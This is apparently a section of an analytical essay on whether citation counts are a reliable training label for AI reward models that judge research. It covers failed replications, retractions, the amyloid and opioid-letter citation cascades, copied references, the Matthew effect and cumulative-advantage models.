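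The newest large set of replications comes from SCORE, a program of the US defense research agency DARPA. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) attempted to replicate 274 claims from 164 papers published in 54 journals between 2009 and 2018. About half the papers replicated (49.3%), and the median effect size, expressed as a correlation, fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. They did not examine what predicts replication, so the paper does not settle whether citations do. A companion preprint from the program, *Assessments of Credibility in the Social and Behavioral Sciences*, compared measures of repeatability with other possible signs of credibility and found a median absolute correlation of 0.08. This result concerns indicators in general, but it gives little reason to expect much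 from any single indicator that is easy to collect.

Tyner and colleagues also applied 13 measures of replication success to their results, and the share of papers that replicated ranged from 28.6% to 74.8% depending on the measure. With a label this noisy and samples of around a hundred papers, a study can easily miss a weak positive or negative relation with citations. Failing to find a relation is therefore not strong evidence that none exists, although a strong positive relation would probably have shown up by now.

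Systems biology, where researchers build mathematical models of cells, is a counterexample. *Bayesian estimation reveals that reproducible models in Systems Biology get more citations* found that reproducible models from 2013 to 2020 had 3.4 more citations on average than non-reproducible ones, or about 30% more. Reproducing a model is a weaker test than replicating an experiment because it requires no new data. The paper attributes the whole 30% to reproducibility, which is too strong, since careful groups may also choose better problems and write more clearly.

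Still, the difference between the fields makes sense. A modeler has to run a published model before extending it, so a broken model loses some potential citations, whereas a psychologist can cite an experiment without repeating it. If that is the mechanism, citations should track correctness best where citing a result requires using it. They could therefore be a better signal in much of machine learning, when other researchers download and run a method, but none of the replication projects above covers computer science or physics, which supply most of Tong and colleagues' training pairs.

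### Citations after a failed replication

Serra-Garcia and Gneezy found almost no correction in citation counts after replication failures were published. The yearly citation gap between papers that failed to replicate and papers that replicated narrowed by about one citation, which was indistinguishable from no change.

They also checked whether later authors cited the failed papers in order to criticize them. Of about 2,500 later citing papers, 83% were accessible, in English and had an in-text citation to examine. They counted a citation as negative if it mentioned the failed replication or described the evidence as mixed. Even by this broad standard, only 12% were negative.

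| Failed papers from | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology | 10% | 8% | 21% | 7% |
| Economics | – | 2% | 14% | 9% |
| *Nature* and *Science* | – | – | – | 15% |

The shares rise in 2018 and then fall, so they don't show authors steadily catching up. The psychology figures omit six heavily cited failures because the team checked only two of the eight papers with more than 100 recent citations. Criticism of those well-known papers may be more common.

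Von Hippel (2022), in *Is psychological science self-correcting?*, found that under 3% of the articles citing the original psychology studies also cited the replication attempt. He concluded that failed replications had done little to reduce the findings' influence. Schafmeister (2021) studied the same replication project. Clark, Connor and Isch (2023), in *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*, summarize the two studies as finding that successful replications were associated with more citations and failed ones with fewer, but that neither effect came close to statistical significance. They also describe a study by Hardwicke and colleagues (2021) of a handful of psychology papers strongly contradicted by replications, in which favorable citations fell slightly and unfavorable ones rose slightly.

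Clark and colleagues thought these samples were too small to detect a moderate effect, so they collected 228 psychology papers that had failed to replicate. They modeled how citations usually rise and fall as a paper ages and tested whether a failed replication changed that pattern. They estimate that it reduced average yearly citations by 14%, from 24.09 to 20.82, and that the decline grew with time.

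The growth of the citation drop over time matters more than its average size. Based on the coefficients of their main model, a paper five years past its failed replication collects roughly 46% fewer citations than it would have otherwise, and a variant fitted to raw counts gives about 32%. If those estimates are right, Serra-Garcia and Gneezy stopped counting too early. *Do Negative Replications Affect Citations?* (Coupé and Reed, 2021) makes this criticism because some of the papers had only one year of citations after the replication.

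However, Clark and colleagues compare each paper's citations only with its own earlier citations. Psychologists became more skeptical of small, surprising experiments during the 2010s, which could have reduced citations to such papers whether or not anyone had tried to replicate them. Clark and colleagues list criticism of past scientific norms as a possible confounder.

Coupé and Reed used a better control in economics. They took 204 papers that other economists had replicated, with negative results for 111, positive for 41 and mixed for 52. For each paper, they looked for others from the same year and field that had collected nearly the same number of citations in every year before the replication appeared. Under one version of the rule, a paper with 20 citations could match only with papers whose yearly counts differed from its own by a total of three or fewer. They then compared the papers'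 later citations.

Negative replications did not reduce citations to the original papers. Replicated papers gained somewhat more citations than the papers they were matched with, perhaps because a replication draws attention to the original. The design is weaker for famous papers because obscure ones are much easier to match. The median replicated paper had 23 citations when its replication appeared, but the median under the strictest matching rule was only 6. The results may therefore not apply to famous papers, whose citations would matter most as a training signal.

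Both studies may be right about their own fields. Psychology's replication crisis included projects that made headlines, while a critical replication in economics often appears as a single article that few people read. In both fields, papers that fail to replicate still receive most of the citations they otherwise would.

### Retracted papers

Retraction has a much bigger effect on citations than a failed replication. Coupé and Reed report two estimates from biomedical research, both from comparing retracted papers with similar unretracted ones. Furman and colleagues (2012) found that retraction cut yearly citations by 65%, and Azoulay and colleagues (2015) put the cut at 69%. Related papers by other authors lost 5 to 10% of their yearly citations. Lu and colleagues (2013) found that earlier papers by the authors who had a paper retracted lost 6.9%, unless they had reported the error themselves.

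Part of the difference between retractions and failed replications is surely the severity of the fault. Journals retract papers for fraud or for errors that invalidate the conclusions, whereas a failed replication may just mean that the original result was due to chance or that the new conditions were different. But visibility probably matters too. A journal attaches a retraction notice to the paper itself, while a failed replication is a separate article, often in another journal, and the original paper's page need not mention it. De Ruiter (2023), in *Automatically Finding and Categorizing Replication Studies*, attributes the continued citing of failed papers to the difficulty of finding replication studies. Von Hippel recommends that journals require authors to cite replications alongside the original findings and that search engines rank replications higher.

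After a 65% cut, a retracted paper still gets about a third of its usual citations, and it keeps the ones it already has. For example, a paper cited 30 times a year for four years, then retracted and cited 10.5 times a year, would have 162 citations after eight years. A sound paper cited 12 times a year would have 96. Under the pairing rule of Tong and colleagues, the judge would be trained to prefer the retracted paper. Developers can at least solve this problem easily by removing retracted papers from the training data.

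### Counting only supporting citations

Critical citations count as much as supportive ones, so a bold claim that provokes twenty rebuttals gets twenty more citations than a duller claim that provokes none. A reward model trained on the totals learns to score bold claims higher. An obvious remedy is to classify each citation as supporting, contrasting or neutral, and train only on the supporting ones.

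The trouble is that there are too few critical citations for this to change much. Suppose a failed paper collects 50 citations a year and a successful one 34, which is the gap of 16 that Serra-Garcia and Gneezy estimated. If 12% of the 50 mention the failure, dropping them leaves 44, and the failed paper is still 10 ahead. Subtracting each critical citation instead of just dropping it leaves 38, which is still ahead. Most of the failed paper's advantage comes from authors who cite it as though nothing had happened, and a classifier would correctly label many of those citations as supporting. (In some areas the unwarranted support builds up from one paper to the next, as later authors cite earlier citers.)

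Timing also limits the remedy. In Clark and colleagues' data, the failed replication came an average of about ten years after the original paper was published. MIRAI predicts citations for only the first five years, so a typical failure would come too late for citations in that window to mention it, and even a very good classifier would have nothing to detect. The newest papers in the other two training sets have had even less time for a failed replication to appear.

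Classifying citations is also difficult. De Ruiter trained a model to distinguish successful replication studies from failed ones. It reached an AUROC of 0.664, meaning it correctly ranks a randomly chosen pair of one success and one failure 66.4% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. The replication studies were whole papers devoted to checking one result, and the verdict was usually the main point. A passing reference gives a classifier much less information, although newer language models would very likely outperform de Ruiter's. It is also unclear whether a citation counts as "supporting" when an author cites a paper only for background and has no opinion on whether it is true.

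Using replication results directly as the label would avoid these problems, but too few exist. *Estimating the replicability of highly cited clinical research (2004–2018)* identified 89 highly cited clinical studies and found a suitable replication for only 24 of them, even though doctors have strong reasons to check such results. Predicting replicability costs less than running replications. The prediction markets worked well for the 80 papers of Serra-Garcia and Gneezy, but in the larger SCORE sample, human and machine predictions had a median correlation of 0.23 with the outcomes. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy also mention earlier text analysis in which words such as "remarkable" and "unexpected" did not predict whether a psychology study would replicate.

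Using citations to decide what to check may be more realistic. In the simulations of *Low replicability can support robust and efficient science*, researchers publish first and then mostly replicate findings whose citation rates reach the top tenth. Citations there measure interest, and a separate experiment tests whether the claim is true. An idea generator could likewise use predicted citations to choose which proposals to test carefully, but the tests would still take a lot of work. According to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), the SCORE program as a whole involved 865 researchers, and its replications covered 164 papers.

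## Citation cascades in two medical literatures

Authors who cite a finding have often learned about it from other papers that cite it, so a claim can collect hundreds of supporting citations without any new evidence. Researchers have traced two medical examples in detail, one about a muscle disease and the other about opioid painkillers.

### The amyloid claim

Beta-amyloid is a protein that builds up in the brain in Alzheimer's disease. Some researchers claim that in inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease, patients' muscle fibers also produce beta-amyloid, which injures the fibers. At least 200 articles include this claim, many presenting it as likely or established, and it has influenced which treatments researchers test.

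Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, collected every English-language paper on the claim indexed in PubMed up to October 2007. He found 242 papers, with 675 citations between them about the claim. He read the text around each citation and classed 636 as supportive, 18 as neutral and 21 as critical.

Most of the 242 papers had no data on whether the claim was true, despite the appearance of overwhelming agreement. Greenberg compared ten that did, of which four supported the claim and six weakened or refuted it. The four supportive papers all came from one laboratory, and two of them probably reported mostly the same data. None of the four counted how many muscle fibers were affected, and the chemicals used to detect beta-amyloid could not reliably tell it apart from the larger protein it comes from.

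Three of the six critical papers came from independent laboratories, which examined 35 patients in total. They found no affected fibers in 28 patients and five or fewer in each of the other seven, although a typical biopsy section has thousands of fibers. Two more, from the same laboratory as the supportive papers, reported that the precursor protein and its messenger RNA also appear in regenerating muscle in the other muscle diseases they examined, which makes them a less plausible cause of this disease.

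The four supportive papers received 94% of the 214 citations to these ten papers, or about 50 each. The six critical papers received about two each. The laboratory's reputation can't explain the difference, because two of the neglected papers were its own. Its researchers never cited one of those two again in this literature, although they cited other experimental papers about beta-amyloid 104 times.

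### Bias, amplification and invention

Greenberg divides the distortions he found into three kinds. He classes the neglect of the six critical papers as citation bias, which he defines as systematically ignoring work that conflicts with a claim. It was most extreme in 17 papers about animal and cell models of the disease, where 31 of the 32 citations of patient data went to the four supportive papers. These researchers had a motive, since a mouse that overproduces the precursor protein is a good model of the disease only if patients' muscles overproduce it too.

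Amplification is the growth of support through papers that have no data on the claim, such as reviews. Between 1996 and 2007 the number of supportive citations grew sevenfold. Greenberg also counted citation paths, which are chains of citations linking one paper to another, and these grew 777-fold to 220,553. The sevenfold increase is a fairer measure of growth because path counts multiply easily. If ten papers cite a review that cites four experiments, they create 40 two-step paths. But the path counts do show how much of the citation network depended on a few papers. Four reviews by a single research group were on 95% of the paths, and no review mentioned the critical data.

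Invention is the creation of facts through citation. One experimental paper had suggested that beta-amyloid deposits "may represent early changes" in the disease, and later papers cited it for the flat statement that the deposits come before other damage. Of 37 citations supporting this detail, nine led to papers that did not address it. Greenberg also includes citations that misreport a paper's findings. One group detected neither beta-amyloid nor its precursor in three of five patients, and found them in only a few fibers of the other two. Three later papers cited this result as confirming the claim.

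To see how much of the claim's authority came from citation bias, Greenberg simulated a network without it. To each supportive statement, he added citations to critical work of equivalent content that was available at the time. He then ran an algorithm that identifies authoritative papers from the pattern of citations. The ten most authoritative papers in the real network all supported the claim, but in the simulated network five of the six neglected papers also became authorities.

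Greenberg examined belief in the claim and ran no experiments, so he did not show that it is false. He chose this claim because it matters to patients, so we cannot infer from his study how common such distortions are. He also acknowledges that part of the imbalance may have an innocent cause, because a laboratory that detects something can write more follow-up papers than one that detects nothing.

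The distortions affected funding too. Greenberg obtained nine grant proposals that the US National Institutes of Health had funded and found citation bias or invention in eight. Funded projects lead to more papers, which are likely to cite the work that justified the grant.

### A five-sentence letter about hospital patients

In January 1980 Jane Porter and Hershel Jick published a short letter in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They had searched the records of 39,946 hospital patients, of whom 11,882 had received at least one narcotic. They found four reasonably well-documented cases of addiction among patients with no history of it, one of them major. They concluded that addiction is rare in medical patients without such a history, despite widespread use of narcotics in hospitals.

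Four cases in 11,882 is about one in 3,000. But the letter has no information on doses, length of treatment or what happened after patients went home, so it is poor evidence about people who take opioids for months to treat back pain.

Leung, Macdonald and colleagues (2017), in *A 1980 Letter on the Risk of Opioid Addiction*, found that the letter had been cited 608 times by March 2017. Eleven other letters that the journal published at around the same time as the 1980 letter had a median of 11 citations. Two reviewers independently checked how each citing article described the letter. Of these articles, 439 (72.2%) used the letter to support the claim that patients who take opioids seldom become addicted, and 491 (80.8%) did not mention that the patients in the letter were in the hospital. CBS News quotes one article that described pain patients with no history of abuse as "literally at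 no risk for addiction".

These errors differ from those in the amyloid papers, because Porter and Jick reported their result accurately and it may well have been true. Later authors extended it to patients Porter and Jick never studied. Some still misreport it. *The opioid epidemic*, a review published months after the 2017 count, describes the four patients as addicted "after leaving the hospital", a detail that is not in the letter.

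In the same literature, an idea spread with no data behind it. Some doctors argued that patients who seemed addicted were often just undertreated for pain, and called this "pseudoaddiction". Greene and Chambers (2015), in *Pseudoaddiction*, found 224 articles that discussed the idea by 2014. Only 18 added anything to the argument for or against it, and none tested it empirically.

Commercial interests probably drove some of the letter's popularity. Leung and colleagues noted a large increase in citations after the painkiller OxyContin came out in 1995. They believe the citations contributed to the opioid crisis by easing doctors' worries about addiction. This is plausible, but citation counts cannot show how doctors' prescribing changed. *The opioid industry's use of scientific evidence to advance claims* traced 15 scientific articles through an archive of opioid industry documents. It found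 3,666 documents that mentioned the articles in support of inaccurate claims, including that opioids are "rarely" addictive.

### How sensible researchers stop adding evidence

Greenberg suggests that the amyloid claim may be an information cascade, in which people accept the prevailing view over any evidence of their own. In the standard model, which economists developed in the early 1990s, people face the same decision one after another. Each has some private evidence and can see what earlier people chose, but not the evidence they had. Even if everyone reasons correctly, they can all make the wrong choice.

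Suppose a claim is equally likely to be true or false, and each researcher has run a small unpublished pilot study that gives the right answer 70% of the time. Researchers who find the evidence evenly balanced go by their own pilot.

1. The first researcher's pilot is positive, so they support the claim.
2. The second researcher's pilot is also positive, so they support it too. If it had been negative, the two results would have canceled out and the second researcher would have rejected the claim.
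3. The third researcher's pilot is negative. They can infer that the first two pilots were positive. Their own result cancels one of these, and the one left over makes the claim 70% likely to be true. They therefore support it, against their own result.
4. The fourth researcher knows that the third would have supported the claim either way, so that choice is uninformative. The fourth is in the same position as the third and also supports the claim, as does everyone afterward.

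After 100 researchers have supported the claim, their choices still reflect the evidence of only two pilots. The probability that the claim is true is 0.7²/(0.7² + 0.3²), or about 84%, the same as after the second researcher. If all 100 had published positive pilots, the claim would be practically certain.

A false claim can also gain everyone's support this way. The first two pilots would both be positive 9% of the time and both negative 49% of the time. Otherwise their results would cancel out and the next two researchers would start afresh. The probability that a false claim eventually gains everyone's support is therefore 0.09/(0.09 + 0.49), or about 16%. If all 100 researchers had published their pilots instead, around 70 would have been negative, and the chance of a positive majority would have been below one in 10,000.

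In theory these cascades are easy to break. If the third researcher had published the negative pilot, the fourth would have seen two positive results and one negative. A second negative result would then have balanced the evidence, and the fourth researcher would have rejected the claim. But the amyloid claim survived six critical papers, so the simple model does not fully explain its persistence. Greenberg adds that many authors probably didn't know about the critical papers, and that those who did had incentives to go along with the claim, because it is easier to publish and win grants with a strong hypothesis that the literature supports. Failed replications in psychology and economics also did little to stop people citing the original studies.

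The case of the opioid letter suggests that a cascade can at least weaken, since Leung and colleagues found that approving citations had become much less common in recent years. However, the letter's citation count cannot fall, and it rises even when authors cite the letter as a cautionary tale. *Opioid Consumption After Upper Extremity Surgery* (2023) reports that the letter has more than 1,500 citations on Google Scholar.

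### References copied with their misprints

The cascade model assumes that people cannot see the evidence behind earlier choices. Researchers can usually find that evidence in the papers, but this helps only if they read them. Mikhail Simkin and Vwani Roychowdhury, electrical engineers at UCLA, found a way to estimate how often authors copy references from other papers' lists.

Simkin and Roychowdhury (2002), in *Read before you cite!*, examined about 4,300 citations to a 1973 physics paper by Kosterlitz and Thouless. In a citation database, 196 of them had misprints, such as a wrong page number. There were only 45 different misprints, and one appeared 78 times. That many authors are very unlikely to have made the same mistake independently, so most presumably copied it.

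If 45 authors introduced the misprints and the other 151 copied them, each misprint was copied about 3.4 times on average. Authors who copy a reference don't know whether it has a misprint, so they should copy correct references just as often. With about 3.4 copies for every reference taken from the original paper, 1/(1 + 3.4), or 23%, of references would come from the original. Simkin and Roychowdhury (2011), in *Theory of citing*, report estimates of this share from 11% to 58% for 12 famous physics papers, and conclude that authors copy about 70–90% of scientific citations.

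Critics disputed this almost immediately. Johannes Stegmann, a medical librarian in Berlin, looked up five of the papers listed with the most common misprint and found that three had cited Kosterlitz and Thouless correctly, so the error was in the database. Simkin and Roychowdhury later checked 88 misprinted citations and found that 16 (18%) were correct in the original articles. Database errors weaken the estimate but don't invalidate it. Even if they accounted for three-fifths of the 78 identical misprints, the share of originals would rise only from 23% to about 30%. Removing cases where authors repeated their own misprints would, on its own, raise it to 29%.

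Another objection is that some typing errors are more likely than others, so authors could repeat one by chance. The original paper put this chance at 1 in 10,000, which assumes that every possible wrong page number is equally likely. That assumption is clearly wrong, and Simkin and Roychowdhury effectively conceded this when they later used 1 in 50. Even at that rate, they would expect the most common misprint to appear about four times, but it appeared 78 times.

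The most serious objection came from Eugene Garfield, who created the Science Citation Index. In *A mathematical theory of citing*, an email discussion named after a later paper by Simkin and Roychowdhury, Garfield (2007) pointed out that authors may copy the citation for a paper they have already read because it is quicker than finding their own copy. Misprints don't show whether an author who copied a citation had read the paper. Simkin and Roychowdhury admit that they cannot rigorously prove that copiers are non-readers, but still call them non-readers.

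The US Office of Research Integrity (2003) reported that a physicist who had studied citation statistics thought about 50% of citing authors had read the original, whereas Simkin and Roychowdhury estimated 20%. In an older study that they discuss, Broadus found that 23% of 148 papers repeated a mistake in a title from a well-known book. Hoerman and Nowicke found seven papers that repeated a quotation from another paper, and six of them kept all three of its distortions.

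It seems that authors often copy reference details and that nobody knows how many of them have not read the paper. The misprint estimates come from citations made by early 2003 to famous physics papers, because obscure papers have too few misprints to analyze. Copying has continued since then. Mindwise's *Citing is Easy, Reading is Hard* includes a more recent case in which 21 papers repeated the same incorrect reference.

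Teplitskiy and colleagues found that references to famous papers tend to be more influential, which is also evidence against the highest estimates of unread citations. But a researcher can get a paper's main idea from a textbook or review, so this influence doesn't prove that they read the original.

### What "highly cited" can mean

A paper with 1,000 citations can have little more independent support than one with 100 if the citing authors' judgments are even slightly correlated. By the formula used earlier for panels of LLM judges, n/(1 + (n − 1)r), if the correlation r between any two citing authors' judgments is 0.05, 100 citations are worth about 17 independent judgments and 1,000 are worth about 20. Nobody has measured this correlation for citations, and it surely varies between papers.

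The "highly cited" label is still informative. In the cascade example, a claim that everyone supports is true 84% of the time, while a single pilot is right 70% of the time. But the label would mean that the first few people to judge the claim favored it, not that a hundred experts checked it.

Matching papers by field and date, as Tong and colleagues do for Scientific Judge, cannot fix this. The ten amyloid papers Greenberg compared were about the same disease and had all appeared by about 1995. Counting only citations within his network, a typical supportive paper has about 50 and a typical critical paper about 2. That gap is easily wide enough for such a pair to enter the judge's training data, where it would train the judge to prefer the supportive paper. Counting only approving citations doesn't help much either, because the opioid letter would still have 439, about 40 times the median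 for the other letters.

Some of the error in these labels is random and should mostly average out in training. For example, nobody reading the five-sentence letter in 1980 could have predicted that a drug launched 15 years later would make it famous. The citation advantage of positive results should not average out, because it recurs across papers and is visible in their abstracts. If authors in many fields keep citing discoveries and ignore the studies that fail to confirm them, a reward model can learn that announcing a discovery brings citations, whether or not the discovery is real.

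## The Matthew effect and chance in citation counts

Well-known authors and papers tend to attract more citations than equally good but obscure ones. Whether this distorts a reward model depends on whether a paper's text contains any hint of its fame.

### Credit for famous scientists

In *The Matthew Effect in Science*, Merton (1968) described how scientists of considerable repute get more recognition for a particular contribution than those who have "not yet made their mark". He named the pattern after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew, in which those who have receive more and those who have not lose even what they have. His main evidence was the sociologist Harriet Zuckerman's interviews with Nobel laureates. The laureates described joint papers for which readers credited only the name they knew, and cases where two people made the same discovery independently but only the better-known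 one became famous for it. Merton found their testimony persuasive because they benefited from the pattern.

Merton thought that prizes widen such gaps because there are never enough of them. The French Academy has only 40 seats, so Descartes, Molière and Proust never got one. Merton said people in their position occupy the "41st chair". They may be as talented as the members, but they don't get the same honors.

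Merton also saw a benefit in the effect. Scientists can read very little of what their colleagues publish. One study he cites found that a chemist reads about half of one percent of the articles in chemistry journals. A famous name draws scientists' attention to work they might otherwise miss.

### Price's rule

In 1976 Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science, gave a formula for a closely related process, cumulative advantage. It concerns the citations a paper already has, whoever wrote it. The chance that the next citation goes to paper i is

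(kᵢ + a) / Σⱼ(kⱼ + a)

where kᵢ is the number of citations paper i has so far and the sum covers all papers. The constant a gives papers with no citations a chance of getting one.

Suppose there are only two papers, identical in quality, and a = 1. Each has an even chance of getting the first citation. If paper A gets it, A's chance of getting the second is 2/3. After two citations, the splits 2–0, 1–1 and 0–2 each have probability 1/3. More generally, after any number of citations, every possible split is equally likely. In the long run, A's share of the citations is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. One paper has at least twice as many citations as the other whenever A's share is below one third or above two thirds, which happens two thirds of the time. If citers instead chose by coin flip, there would almost never be a twofold gap after 300 citations.

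The result depends heavily on a. With a = 10, early citations matter less, and a twofold gap opens in only about 13% of histories.

Citation counts alone can't show whether Price's rule is operating. For two identical papers, the rule produces citation histories with exactly the same statistics as a model in which one paper has more appeal, by a fixed amount drawn at random, and every citer chooses independently. In both cases the early leader usually stays ahead. To separate the two explanations, researchers need a situation where fame changes and the work stays the same.

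### Citations after a prize

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a large American research funder, appoints leading biomedical scientists as investigators, which brings them money and prestige. Azoulay, Stuart and Wang (2014), in *Matthew: Effect or Fable?*, tested whether an appointment increased citations to papers the scientist had already published. The money can't improve a paper already in print, so this design isolates the effect of prestige much better than comparing later papers would.

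In the 2012 working paper, the team compared 424 investigators appointed between 1984 and 2003 with 2,375 other scientists who had won early-career prizes in the same fields. For each paper by a future investigator, they looked for a twin by someone in the second group. The twin had to come from the same journal and year, have a similar number of authors, and list the scientist in the same author position as the investigator. It also needed a nearly identical citation history up to the year before the appointment. They found twins for 3,636 of 7,469 papers.

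The overall effect was small. The team's graphs showed no clear gain for papers published two or more years before the appointment. Papers published in the year just before the appointment gained an average of 24 extra citations over the next ten years, about 35% of the control papers' average total of 68. That increase would move a paper from the 72nd to the 81st percentile.

MIT News, in *How the Matthew effect helps some scientific papers gain popularity*, reports an overall increase of 12%. The averages in the working paper give a similar figure of about 11%. From the year before appointment to ten years after it, the investigators' papers gained an average of 39.6 citations and their twins gained 35.7.

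The team also estimated how the gain varied for papers from the year before the appointment. The table gives the extra citations per year implied by their regressions.

| Easier to judge | Extra citations | Harder to judge | Extra citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher-impact journal | 1.3 | Lower-impact journal | 2.6 |
| Less novel topic | 0.8 | More novel topic | 2.3 |
| Draws mainly on its own field | 0.9 | Draws more on other fields | 3.5 |
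| Scientist already well cited | 0.3 | Scientist less cited | 2.9 |

Prestige seems to matter most when readers have little else to judge a paper by, so citation counts depend more on who wrote the paper when the work is novel.

Even the 24 citations may partly reflect quality. The clearest gain was for papers with a year or less of citations before the appointment, which are also the hardest to match with twins by citation history. HHMI's selection committee may have recognized that some of these papers were better than their early counts suggested. Azoulay and colleagues checked that committee-level scientists were not producing the extra citations themselves, but that check doesn't rule out good judgment by the committee.

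On the other hand, the study could miss much of the Matthew effect. The scientists in the control group had also won prizes, so the study compares eminent scientists with slightly more eminent ones. A larger jump in status might have a larger effect. The design also deliberately excludes the effects of the better laboratories, students and funding that prestige brings, which Merton considered an important part of the process.

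### Hidden author names

Merton tells a story about Lord Rayleigh, a British physicist who later won a Nobel Prize. Rayleigh submitted a paper that was missing his name, and a committee rejected it as the work of a crank. When the committee learned who had written it, they found it had merit after all.

In *What's in a (Missing) Name?*, Simcoe and Waguespack (2009) found a similar situation on a large scale. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) develops the internet's technical standards. Anyone can submit a proposal, and the IETF announces each one by email. Between 2000 and 2003, clerical staff who were too busy to type every author's name sometimes wrote "et al" instead, though the first page of the proposal still listed them all.

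Simcoe and Waguespack measured status by whether any author had chaired an IETF working group, a role similar to that of a journal editor. Staff were more likely to write "et al" just before meetings, when many proposals arrived at once and each probably got less attention. In a simple comparison, the effects of the rush would therefore look like effects of the missing names. To avoid this, the researchers took the drop in publication rates when "et al" hid a high-status author and subtracted the drop when it hid only ordinary authors.

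Their estimates for proposals that individuals had submitted on their own initiative are:

| | All names listed | Name hidden |
|---|---|---|
| No chair among the authors | 5.5% published | 0.5% published |
| Chair among the authors | 15.5% published | 3.9% published |

Hiding ordinary names was associated with a drop of 5 percentage points, and hiding a chair's name with a drop of 11.6 points. The difference of 6.6 points is about two thirds of the 10-point advantage chairs had when their names were visible. The later journal version, *Status, Quality, and Attention*, puts this share at up to three quarters.

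These estimates are imprecise because they rely on only 127 proposals with a hidden chair. When Simcoe and Waguespack also included the number of standards documents the authors had published, the separate effect of hiding a chair disappeared, but the effect of hiding an experienced author remained. Readers may have responded more to an author's track record than to the position of chair.

Authors' names had no measurable effect on proposals that working groups had already adopted, about 47% of which the IETF went on to publish. People were going to read those anyway. For individual proposals, a visible chair's name led to discussion on more email lists, and apparently to more revisions. Fame may have improved some of these proposals by attracting useful comments. If so, part of the advantage is in the text, and a later reader would be right to judge the better-known author's document to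 be better.

After publication, documents with a chair among their authors received more citations from other IETF documents, but not clearly more from patents or academic articles. This may be because people cite prominent members of their community partly out of deference, or because chairs work on problems that matter mostly to the IETF. Either would affect a citation predictor trained on papers from one community. Li and Jacobson's predictor is an example when it counts only citations between arXiv papers.

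### When people can see what is popular

Neither of these studies tests whether the same work would succeed again if history were rerun. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) tested this with music in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*. They created a website where 14,341 recruited participants could listen to, rate and download 48 songs by unknown bands.

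Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers used their downloads to measure each song's quality, or at least its appeal to this audience. The other participants also saw how many earlier participants had downloaded each song. The researchers divided this second group at random into eight "worlds", each with its own download counts starting from zero, so the same songs had eight separate histories.

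In all eight worlds, the popular songs were more popular and the unpopular songs less popular than when people chose independently. Which songs became popular also varied more between worlds than between groups of independent listeners. Both effects were stronger in a second experiment, which listed the songs in order of popularity instead of at random. The most appealing songs rarely did badly and the least appealing rarely did well, but the rest could end up almost anywhere in the rankings.

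In *Leading the Herd Astray*, a follow-up with 12,207 participants, Salganik and Watts (2008) inverted the true popularity ranking, so that the least downloaded songs appeared to be the most downloaded. The false popularity became real for most songs, although the very best songs eventually recovered.

Social influence should be weaker for references than for songs when citing a paper requires using it. But researchers also see popularity figures while they search, since Google Scholar shows a citation count with each result.

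The survey by Teplitskiy and colleagues suggests that citation counts affect how people read as well as what they cite. Respondents typically found highly cited papers earlier in their projects and more often through colleagues, and read them more closely. Some of this is probably because the papers were better. But in the survey's experiment, readers thought less of a paper after seeing a low count, which would also give them less reason to study it carefully.

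### Separating fitness from cumulative advantage

If both appeal and earlier citations affect a paper's count, a model might be able to separate them. Dashun Wang, Chaoming Song and Albert-László Barabási proposed one in *Quantifying Long-Term Scientific Impact* (2013). In their model, the rate at which a paper gains citations depends on how many it already has, its age, and its fitness, which represents how strongly the research community responds to its novelty and importance. The rate can be written as

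new citations per year = λ × (c + m) × p(t)

Here c is the paper's current citation count and λ is its fitness relative to other papers. The constant m plays the same role as a in Price's rule, and the researchers set it to 30, roughly the number of references in a paper. The function p(t) describes how interest in the paper rises and then fades as it ages. Its peak and speed differ between papers.

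Solving the equation gives the count at any age:

c(t) = m × (e^(λΦ(t)) − 1)

Φ(t) is the fraction of the paper's period of interest that has passed, so it rises from 0 to 1. A paper with λ = 1 collects 30 × (e − 1), or about 52, citations over its lifetime, and one with λ = 2 collects about 192. Cumulative advantage magnifies differences in fitness, so raising λ by 10%, from 2 to 2.2, adds about 26% to the total.

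The model fits the citation histories of many physics papers well. The researchers also used it to forecast a paper's later citations by estimating λ and the two timing parameters from its first few years.

In a 2014 comment, Jian Wang, Yajun Mei and Diana Hicks reported that the forecasts were poor. About 15% of papers got implausibly large parameter estimates, including values of λ above 10, which by the formula means more than 660,000 citations. They found that using a paper's early citations as the estimate of its later citations worked better. The original researchers, with Huawei Shen, replied that the model had overfitted, which is common when three parameters are fitted to only a few years of data, and that a standard correction made its forecasts better than the simple method. Both sides may be right, since the correction keeps the estimates away from extreme values and the first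 version lacked it.

The model also helps put a rough limit on how much luck matters. If m = 30 is right, a few early citations hardly change a paper's prospects. Two identical papers that follow Price's rule with a = 30 would end up with a twofold gap in under 1% of histories, compared with two thirds when a = 1. However, m was a fixed choice in this model, so it is not a measurement of that limit.

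Training a reward model on fitness (λ) instead of citation counts would accomplish very little. Lifetime citations always rise with λ, so in any pair of papers, the one with higher fitness also has more lifetime citations, and the label would be the same. Fitness would help only with papers whose citation histories are incomplete. It also wouldn't remove the effect of fame, because the equation has no term for the author's reputation or for newspaper coverage. If a famous name raises a paper's citation rate throughout its life, the estimate of λ will include that effect.

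### Noise and learnable fame

Most of what makes a paper famous is missing from the text a reward model reads, and some of it is unrelated to anything in that text. Suppose papers with one kind of abstract would get more citations than similar papers 70% of the time without luck, and luck reverses one result in five. These papers will then win 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 62% of the time. The reward model will be less confident and need more examples, but it will still score the right abstracts higher. Tong and colleagues have hundreds of thousands of training pairs, so their model can tolerate a lot of this kind of noise.

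Training only on pairs with a wide citation gap protects against luck less than it seems to. Under Price's rule with a = 1, in about 82% of histories one of two identical papers would eventually gain the 30% lead that Tong and colleagues require. The judge's results show that real pairs depend less on chance than this extreme case. If chance alone decided a fraction f of the pairs, even a perfect judge would get only half of those right, for an overall accuracy of 1 − f/2. The largest version of Scientific Judge scored 83.1% on pairs of papers from 2025, so chance alone can have decided at most about a third of them.

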